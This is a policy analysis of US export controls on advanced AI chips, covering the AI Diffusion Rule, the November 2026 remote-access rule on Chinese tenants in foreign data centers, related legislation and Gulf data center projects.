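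*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers a larger role. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records, check customers' claims about their work, and act against customers that broke the rules. The 2024 proposal called for only the record-keeping. It was also far more demanding of small customers than the researchers' schemes, and far vaguer about large ones. The researchers' schemes suited this purpose better, because only a few customers can rent enough chips for a frontier training run.

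### How the AI Diffusion Rule limited chips

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. Earlier controls had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), added limits on large clusters in countries that weren't under embargo. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but made exceptions for much of that trade. The licence requirement started at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's, or lower for chips with more processing power per unit of area.

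Countries fell into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Norway, Britain and Taiwan, could generally get chips without a licence. The D:5 countries and Macau could expect a refusal. All other countries were in the middle tier. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed names India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples, and the tier also included Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The locations of a company's headquarters and its data center both counted, so a Malaysian company building in Japan didn't get Japan's treatment.

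Middle-tier buyers faced several limits, which convert to H100s at a TPP of about 15,800 each.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
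| National authorisation, per company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, per company, late 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National authorisation, per company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A company that bought the maximum small order of 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilisation. The country allocation, for buyers with no special authorisation, was equivalent to 50,000 H100s, or only about 22,000 B200s at the same total processing performance (TPP). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the allocation as enough to serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses.

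National authorisation was for companies that wanted to build on a larger scale, and their chips did not count against the country's allocation. BIS set the company limits about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need. Even so, the 2027 limit was more than xAI's Colossus held in June 2025, so the rule would hardly have shut these countries out of AI.

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners could instead apply for a universal authorisation, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

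*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, sets out the strict conditions that came with both kinds of authorisation. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies with national authorisation had to give BIS a list of their customers twice a year and show how they would verify that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. The owner also had to stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, so a data center company couldn't hold this status and run Huawei processors alongside Nvidia's.

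### How it would have limited offshore training

The rule controlled trained models as well as chips. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer hasn't published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally refuse a licence for a company headquartered outside the top tier. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on controlled chips. A Chinese developer that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train such a model would have needed a licence to send the weights to China.

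Controls on exporting model weights would have been hard to enforce, since a trillion-weight model takes less than half an hour to transfer. The diffusion rule therefore also placed a duty on chip owners. A buyer in a top-tier country had to certify that it wouldn't rent the chips to companies headquartered outside that tier for training a controlled model. Companies with universal or national authorisation had to accept a similar ban. This is an important legal precedent for later attempts to control remote access, because BIS made a promise about rentals a condition of getting the hardware and didn't have to treat the rental itself as an export.

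ByteDance's lease of 2,304 B200s in Norway could probably have gone ahead under the rule, because those chips would take about 18 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Tencent's 15,000 in Japan could reach that total in 86 days, so Datasection would have had to make sure that Tencent used them for other work, such as training smaller models or answering users' questions. The rule explicitly let authorised providers rent out chips for inference.

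The rule would have restricted Southeast Asia more. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, more than both countries' standard allocations combined, although any that arrived before 2025 wouldn't have counted. Oracle could have kept 100,000 chips in Johor only if it owned at least 1.4 million similar ones in total. These limits didn't depend on anyone recognising a Chinese tenant, so they would probably have worked better than the limits on training. They might also have pushed tenants toward Norway or Japan, where chips were easier to get.

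The training threshold was too high to cover most Chinese models of the time. DeepSeek V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. The rule also did not control published weights, so a developer could have brought its model home by publishing it. The rule's text doesn't make clear whether a provider could have rented chips for a model that the customer only intended to publish.

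Another exemption covered closed models that were no more capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. This would have let Chinese developers weaken the control, because each time a company like Moonshot published a stronger model, closed models up to that level could have become exempt.

### The case for the Diffusion Rule and the objections to it

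The Bureau of Industry and Security argued for controlling model weights because a thief needs to copy them only once, and nobody can then prevent further copies. It justified the chip controls by citing reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries with no licence requirement. It also wanted foreign companies to have enough chips to find useful applications that American firms would miss. It set the limits three years ahead to make planning easier.

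Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, saying it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The European Commission objected that EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so a company in Poland faced limits that a competitor in Germany did not. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed thought companies headquartered in the middle tier would be at a significant disadvantage unless they obtained national authorisation.

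The Europeans had a stronger complaint than Nvidia, which had sales to lose and was objecting to limits that most foreign buyers would never have reached. Few of the offshore rentals that prompted this debate were in the EU members that BIS left in the middle tier, while Japan and Norway, where Tencent and ByteDance leased chips, were in the top tier. The tiers reflected how far the United States trusted each government, which is a poor guide to who rents chips from that country's companies.

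Companies would have had to comply with the diffusion rule from 15 May 2025. Just before that date, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The agency now argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The replacement did not come until November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* that the Commerce Department shelved several drafts in the meantime, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

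### Guidance, licence conditions and a memo

In May 2025, as it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance that warned about training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance covered selling chips to a foreign cloud provider for such training, and also applied to Americans who supported the work. The warning applied only if a supplier or cloud company knew of such a use. It set no threshold in chips or operations, so even ten chips could be too many if the provider knew what they were for.

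A rule that depends on what a provider knows can tempt the provider not to ask questions. Export law partly addresses this by inferring knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts. But the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial training. A Chinese company that trains a general-purpose model for its own customers gives the provider little reason to suspect anything, even if the army later buys the model.

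The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to avoid giving unauthorised users remote access to the chips. This did little about offshore training because those chips were in China. Shipments to countries such as Malaysia and Norway generally needed no licence, so BIS had nothing to attach a similar condition to.

The memo of May 2026 reaffirmed the October 2023 licence requirement for chips sent to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Doubts about that requirement may have come from the Diffusion Rule, which had narrowed the section on companies with Chinese parents to less powerful chips, since the most powerful ones would need a licence worldwide. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a company could argue that it was free to ship the most powerful chips to a Chinese subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia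 without a licence. The memo rejected that reading but did not change the rules on rentals.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House first passed a version of this bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Wise, a trade lawyer, warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work.

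The bill wouldn't ban any rental by itself. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS would have to write regulations specifying which items and customers need a licence. The House text would let those regulations cover any foreign person who uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would cover negligent as well as deliberate access, making it much broader than the May 2025 guidance.

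The Senate text is limited to infrastructure as a service, and it is narrower in other ways too. According to IAPS, it covers only items on the government's list of controlled goods, and only customers that are governments, companies or people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies count if they are located or headquartered in those places, or under their jurisdiction. It is unclear whether this includes a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, which is what ByteDance used for its lease in Norway. If the Senate wants to stop such leases, it should name parent companies explicitly, as the chip rules do.

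Current law doesn't make clear whether using an AI model over the internet counts as exporting it. IAPS reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic cut off access to the models, but the department's letter didn't settle the question. The House text seems broad enough to let BIS control remote use of models.

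The Senate had not yet voted on the bill at the end of July 2026. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the bill a meaningful chance of becoming law and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. BIS issued its own rule in November, before the Senate had acted.

### What a provider can find out about its customer

The largest customers are the most important to identify and also the easiest. At the rate ByteDance seems to have paid in Norway, about $2.36 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on B200s would cost around $73 million. A provider and its lenders will want to know who is paying a bill that size, so a know-your-customer rule would add little work for the provider. Most of the cost of the 2024 proposal would have come from small foreign accounts, about which providers normally know very little.

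Ownership is harder to establish. The 2024 proposal focused on individuals who own at least 25 percent of a company, but a large company with many shareholders may have no such owner. The chip rules depend instead on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A know-your-customer rule meant to support them should explicitly require this information, with evidence, because a subsidiary's own paperwork may not mention its parent.

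The provider can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could usually tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much computing power the training took, using non-confidential information they mostly already have. That would be enough to apply a threshold like 10²⁶ operations without reading anyone's data.

Power use and network traffic during training wouldn't show what a model was for, because they can be much the same for a shopping app's model and an army's. A customer that splits its work among several providers, or rents through a reseller, also looks smaller to each provider. A government could add up the providers' reports, but only if it could compel all of them to report. The 2024 proposal wouldn't have let the United States compel reports from most of the companies known to rent chips to Chinese developers.

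Nobody knows how well such a rule would work, because the United States never enforced one. The Norwegian lease suggests that it would at least inform the government sooner. The parties signed the loan agreement for the chips in June 2025, but the public did not learn that the tenant belonged to ByteDance until September 2026. A provider required to identify and report its tenant's parent company could have told the government more than a year earlier. But until BIS changed the rules in November 2026, the government would generally have had no grounds to make Nscale refuse the tenant.

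## What the November 2026 remote-access rule requires and what followed

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to impose it without prior notice and comment. Companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

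The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order replaced one term with the other.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who decide on licences are therefore applying a rule they did not write, and some of its terms are unclear.

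### Licences that depend on the tenant

The main requirement applies to chips going to any data center that will give a company from Macau or a D:5 country "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power, defined as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) counts a company as coming from such a place if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

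The parent-company test covers Spring, the Singapore company through which ByteDance rented in Norway. The word "indirect" should cover a reseller between the data center and the real user. Suppliers and data centers have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This requirement resembles the know-your-customer rule that BIS proposed in 2024 and never finalised, but it also applies to providers with no American parent, because they need American chips.

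The licence requirement covers the delivery of a chip and later changes in its use, but BIS still hasn't declared that renting out a chip is exporting it. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for local hospitals and then leases 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. No chip moves, but export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the company needs a licence before the lease begins. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. A server maker abroad also can't avoid the requirement by showing that American parts make up only a small share of its product, as it often can under other export rules.

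BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", so a provider can't stay under the threshold simply by spreading a tenant across buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company with 500 H100s at each of two such sites is counted as having 1,000. The rule is less clear when two unrelated companies own the sites and only the tenant's software connects them, since the owners may not know about each other.

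It also matters whether BIS counts tenants' chips together. Its introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold if BIS counts their chips together, but far below it if BIS counts each company separately. A cautious provider will probably count them together.

BIS will review applications case by case instead of banning rentals, so it could approve a rental for an e-commerce company and refuse one for an AI developer, or approve both during trade talks.

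Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, need no licence under this requirement because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the exemption complicates enforcement because TikTok, ByteDance's best-known product, depends on a recommender system, and the chips that run one can also train a language model. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running throughout the lease, which is harder than counting chips.

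### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so 758 of them total 11,999,443 and the 759th crosses the threshold. It takes fewer chips to cross it if they are faster. A B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

The B300 is no faster than a B200 at 16 or 8 bits, but at 4 bits it runs three times as fast as at 8. It performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. US chip rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP, so a B300 counts as 1.5 B200s even if the tenant never uses 4-bit arithmetic.

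| Chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips a tenant can use without exceeding 12 million | 16-bit operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The last column assumes 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier examples. For the H100 the calculation is

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

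A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The model uses two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. By this rule, 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a model of about 26 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A design like DeepSeek's, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, could have many more weights in total for the same number of operations.

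At this rate, 758 H100s would take about five months to match DeepSeek V3, four years to match Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and more than fifty years to match Grok 4. So a developer that stays below the threshold at one site can't train anything close to a 2026 frontier model there. It can still run experiments, adjust an existing model or distill a better one, which is a large part of what Chinese developers need.

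The threshold is low compared with earlier rules. It is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that a middle-tier company could have imported each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That rule's training restrictions started at 10²⁶ operations, which 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform. The new threshold is the same for training and for answering users' questions (inference), so a provider cannot avoid it by promising that a cluster is only for inference.

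At the rate ByteDance seems to have paid in Norway, renting 333 B200s for 90 days would cost about $1.7 million, so providers will have to investigate some fairly small customers. But every offshore lease with a published chip count is well above the threshold. ByteDance's cluster in Norway and INF Tech's in Indonesia are each about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan is 45 times.

### Five countries and an exception for American companies

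The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. A data center in Johor therefore can't buy the chips without a licence even if it serves only Malaysians, though one in Norway that serves only Europeans still can.

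American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption doesn't cover the requirement about Chinese tenants, so Oracle could import chips into Johor for its own customers without a licence, but would need one to give ByteDance more than 12 million TPP there. Together, the two requirements favour American cloud companies over local ones, because a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence even for chips that no Chinese company will use.

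Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the government hasn't published country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were probably chosen because the main allegations of diversion involve companies there. Brazil is harder to explain because none of the well-known cases involves it. The government may have unpublished information, or it may expect the trade to move there next.

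BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. Import restrictions are unusual in an export rule, and they could cost an economy that sells a lot of electronics to the United States far more than losing a few data centers would.

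The new rule also affects chip factories, which already have to presume that the most advanced processors they make are AI chips for data centers unless someone shows otherwise. It leaves designers in countries that need a licence with fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Without this change, a company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips in Singapore might have had an affiliate there design chips, then ordered them from a factory in Taiwan.

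Finally, the rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. According to Morrison Foerster, a licence exception for advanced-computing manufacturing remains, as does BIS's worldwide authority over foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology. That authority lets BIS regulate a chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Norwegian data center without entering the United States.

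### The dispute over chips already in place

Data centers that were already giving Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean that BIS will block their next chips.

It is harder to say whether those data centers had already broken the law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, takes the conventional view that export controls had not barred such rentals. But Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

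Much of the disagreement is probably about what the word "for" means. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which a supplier already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. On a narrow reading, chips are for a Chinese company only if it buys them or takes possession of them. A broad reading would also cover a cluster that a provider buys to fill one order from ByteDance.

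The narrow reading is probably the better one for ordinary leases, because the broad reading fits the history badly. BIS had treated cloud computing as outside the regulations since 2009, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 because its members believed that rentals were legal. Also, if any export of chips for a Chinese tenant already needed a licence, a new requirement that starts at 12 million TPP would add little. The broad reading makes some sense for a lease that gives one tenant every chip for as long as the chips last, and prosecutors might still win a case where the Chinese tenant paid for the chips in advance.

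The answer matters to others besides the original exporter, because export law generally forbids anyone to use, finance or service an item they know was exported illegally. A bank with a loan secured on a cluster, or an engineer who replaces its failed chips, could therefore also be breaking the law.

BIS had offered some reassurance about this in its memo of 31 May 2026 on chips for Chinese-owned companies. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that, "until further notice", the memo did not require data centers that may have received chips without a valid licence to stop using or servicing them. The reassurance was for "bona fide operators", a term that BIS did not define, as Holland & Knight (2026) notes. BIS also never ruled out enforcement action over the original exports.

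To keep its Chinese tenants, an operator has to apply for a licence and tell BIS which chips it has, when they arrived and who has been using them. If BIS thinks the original export was illegal, the operator will have given it the evidence. An operator that is unsure whether its chips were exported legally may therefore prefer to drop the tenants quietly. BIS would then get the result it wants, but it would learn less about how much computing power Chinese companies had been renting.

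### Data centers inside the United States

The rule probably doesn't reach a data center in Texas or Virginia, because the licence covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data center in Texas is none of these. The wording leaves some doubt, since BIS refers in its summary to "overseas" data centers and a few pages later to data centers "wherever located". The second phrase most likely means that Norway and Japan count as well as Malaysia.

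So a Chinese company that can no longer rent computing power in Johor can still try to rent it from an American provider in the United States. The US government's main means of stopping an ordinary commercial rental there would be the Remote Access Security Act, if the Senate passes it. If an American provider links a data center in Virginia to one in Johor, BIS might count the chips at both when deciding whether the next shipment to Johor needs a licence.

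### Nvidia's condition and the rush to rent

Nvidia had begun to restrict the trade before the government did. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction as "it will definitely hurt business".

The condition, which limits the share of revenue a provider can earn from Chinese customers, would have hurt Nscale, at least in 2025, when ByteDance's subsidiary supplied about $24 million of its $33 million in revenue. To keep that tenant and meet the condition, Nscale would have needed about $25 million from customers outside China, and it had $9 million. The condition does little to restrict a large provider. A cloud company with $10 billion a year in sales could earn $4.9 billion of it from Chinese customers, enough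 to pay for about 237,000 B200s for a year at ByteDance's rate in Norway. The condition protects Nvidia from the embarrassment of supplying companies that exist mainly to serve China, but it doesn't cap the computing power that China rents.

By 12 November Chinese companies expected stricter controls. The controversy over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed's Alice Huang had made new controls politically attractive. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a major Chinese cloud provider discussing whether to lock in capacity abroad, and smaller developers considering approaching the big providers in Southeast Asia. Traders in China had started stockpiling restricted chips. The companies were worried about the bill in the Senate, but at about the same time The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing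 Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that a rule was nearly ready.

The rush can't have gained them much, because the rule doesn't permanently exempt leases signed before it. It allows only the 90 days for services already running, which excludes reservations for chips that hadn't arrived. Companies that bought smuggled chips benefited more from the warning, since those chips were already illegal and the new rule doesn't change that.

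Moonshot gave up its $150 million Indonesian deal within days of the announcement, according to two people who spoke to The Information. At the price per chip of Tencent's deal in Japan, $150 million would cover roughly 1,900 B200s, more than five times the threshold. Moonshot could have waited for its provider to apply for a licence, but it may have thought the application would fail because the White House had publicly accused Moonshot of breaking export rules four months earlier.

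The sellers of Nvidia chips who reportedly refused to supply any neocloud with Chinese tenants went further than the law requires, since the rule lets a data center outside the five countries rent up to 333 B200s to a Chinese company without a licence. Their caution is sensible, because a seller can't easily check how many chips each tenant uses and risks prosecution if a tenant exceeds the limit. The rule may therefore remove more computing power than its threshold suggests while sellers remain this cautious. Some of the $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business that SemiAnalysis counted is probably due to this caution.

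### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

China objected the day after the announcement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). The commerce ministry complained that the United States was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, which accurately describes what the rule does. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry as promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way".

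Neither ministry named a countermeasure. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and its conditional wording left room for a deal. Case-by-case licensing also leaves the US room for a deal, since BIS can relax the rule without rewriting it.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule for closing a loophole that China had long exploited. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Blackwells, but BIS has been willing to consider sales of H200s to China since January 2026. A Chinese company now has to ask permission to rent an H200 in Norway, although it can also ask permission to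 buy one for use in China.

Companies that run data centers have until January to argue for changes. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It also suggests they consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. That would be a reasonable way to comply, but it could also help a provider keep each Chinese cluster just small enough to avoid a licence.

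### How to tell whether the rule works

Cancelled contracts are a good sign for the rule's supporters, but they show only that Chinese companies have left particular data centers. If the same companies rent in Virginia, buy smuggled servers or spread their work across forty small clusters, the rule has only changed where they get their computing power. BIS published no figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were reaching remotely, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so anyone measuring a decline has to start from private estimates of 670,000 to about a million H100-equivalents.

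Suppose Chinese rentals above the threshold fall by 500,000 H100-equivalents over the next year, and the rule causes smuggling, American rentals and small clusters to grow by a combined 100,000. Leakage would be 20 percent, and supporters could fairly call the rule a success. If that growth were 400,000, leakage would be 80 percent, and the rule would mostly have created paperwork and made the remaining trade harder to see.

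Rental prices should show sooner than chip counts whether the rule is keeping chips from Chinese developers. Bloomberg estimated that renting the disputed B300 servers in Qingyang cost about four and a half times the American rate. If the rule is working, that gap should widen, because Chinese developers will be bidding for fewer chips at home. Rents in Johor might also fall until other customers take the empty machines. If the gap stays the same, Chinese companies have probably found another way to get the chips. A jump in the black-market price of a B300 rack is harder to interpret, since it could mean that smuggling has become more difficult or that more buyers want smuggled racks.

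The pattern of leases would also be informative, because few customers need exactly 330 B200s. If many new Singapore companies start renting that many at sites with no network link between them, somebody is designing leases around the threshold, and BIS would have to lower it or start adding up tenants' leases across providers.

Licence decisions will give the first official evidence, if BIS publishes them. A large number of applications before 17 February would show that operators take the rule seriously. An operator that neither applies nor drops its Chinese tenants would be more revealing, because BIS would then have to cut off the operator's chip supply or show that it won't carry out its threat.

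Congress cares most about the quality of Chinese models, but in the short run that is a poor test of the rule. A model released in early 2027 may have finished training before the rule existed, and distillation can hide a chip shortage for a while. A longer gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2028 would be better evidence, provided nothing else had held back or helped the Chinese developers by then.

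## Whether the Gulf buildouts escape US limits or extend US control

The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to the United Arab Emirates in 2023, three years before it did so for Malaysia. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) explains that officials feared China would get the chips through intermediaries. Saudi buyers need licences too. The UAE and Saudi Arabia now plan some of the world's largest AI data centers, and the US government is supplying chips in return for investment and promises about China.

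Supporters of these deals think they keep the Gulf's computing power under American control. Critics think they put it where American law has little force and give Gulf rulers something to bargain with. The evidence up to December 2026 favours the supporters, but mostly because so little of the computing power is running yet.

### What is planned and what is running

The biggest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 gigawatts. The two countries' presidents unveiled it in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42.

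The first gigawatt is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026), builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW by 8 December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. So G42 has built 4 percent of the campus, and none of it is known to be serving customers. G42's data center company, Khazna, is also about to deliver a 100 MW site in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

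Saudi Arabia's projects mostly belong to Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), including some smaller projects with American partners. Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center for xAI with Humain in November 2025. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

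Humain has some chips running. *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026) reported in August that systems using AMD's MI355X, a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, were live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. Amazon's separate Saudi cloud project was due to launch by the end of the year, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

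| Project | Who leads it | Announced power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | G42 | 5 GW | 200 MW built and in commissioning |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle and others | 1 GW | The same 200 MW |
| Ajman | Khazna (G42) | 100 MW | Due for delivery |
| Humain's whole programme | Humain | Over 6 GW | Some AMD systems running |
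| Humain and xAI | Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Planned |
| Humain and Nvidia | Humain | Up to 84 MW | First phase due to start in late 2026 |

Humain's loans are a better guide to its progress than its announcements. In November 2026 a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides this into $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW and $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW. Building the grid first makes sense if grid connections are the main source of delay, but 25 MW of chips is less than half a percent of Humain's 6 GW plan.

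Humain is looking for outside money for the rest. It wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warns that the company could struggle to put its projects in order and find customers for them.

### How the Gulf gets its chips

The Gulf attracts buildouts because its governments can offer land, energy and state funds without the long wait for a grid connection typical in the United States. But they can't make the chips. Until November 2026, a private company in Johor could simply order chips from Nvidia, while G42 had to wait for two governments to agree and then for BIS to issue a licence.

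In their May 2025 agreement, the United States and the UAE promised strong security standards, easier approval for Emirati investment in the United States, and a joint working group to monitor progress, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech* (2025). Bloomberg had reported days earlier that the UAE might import 500,000 advanced chips a year through 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). Invezz identifies the chips as H100s, but later reports refer to Nvidia's latest chips, which would more than double the computing power allowed.

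The licences came more slowly and covered fewer chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments, while G42 had to keep negotiating. A month later the department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many.

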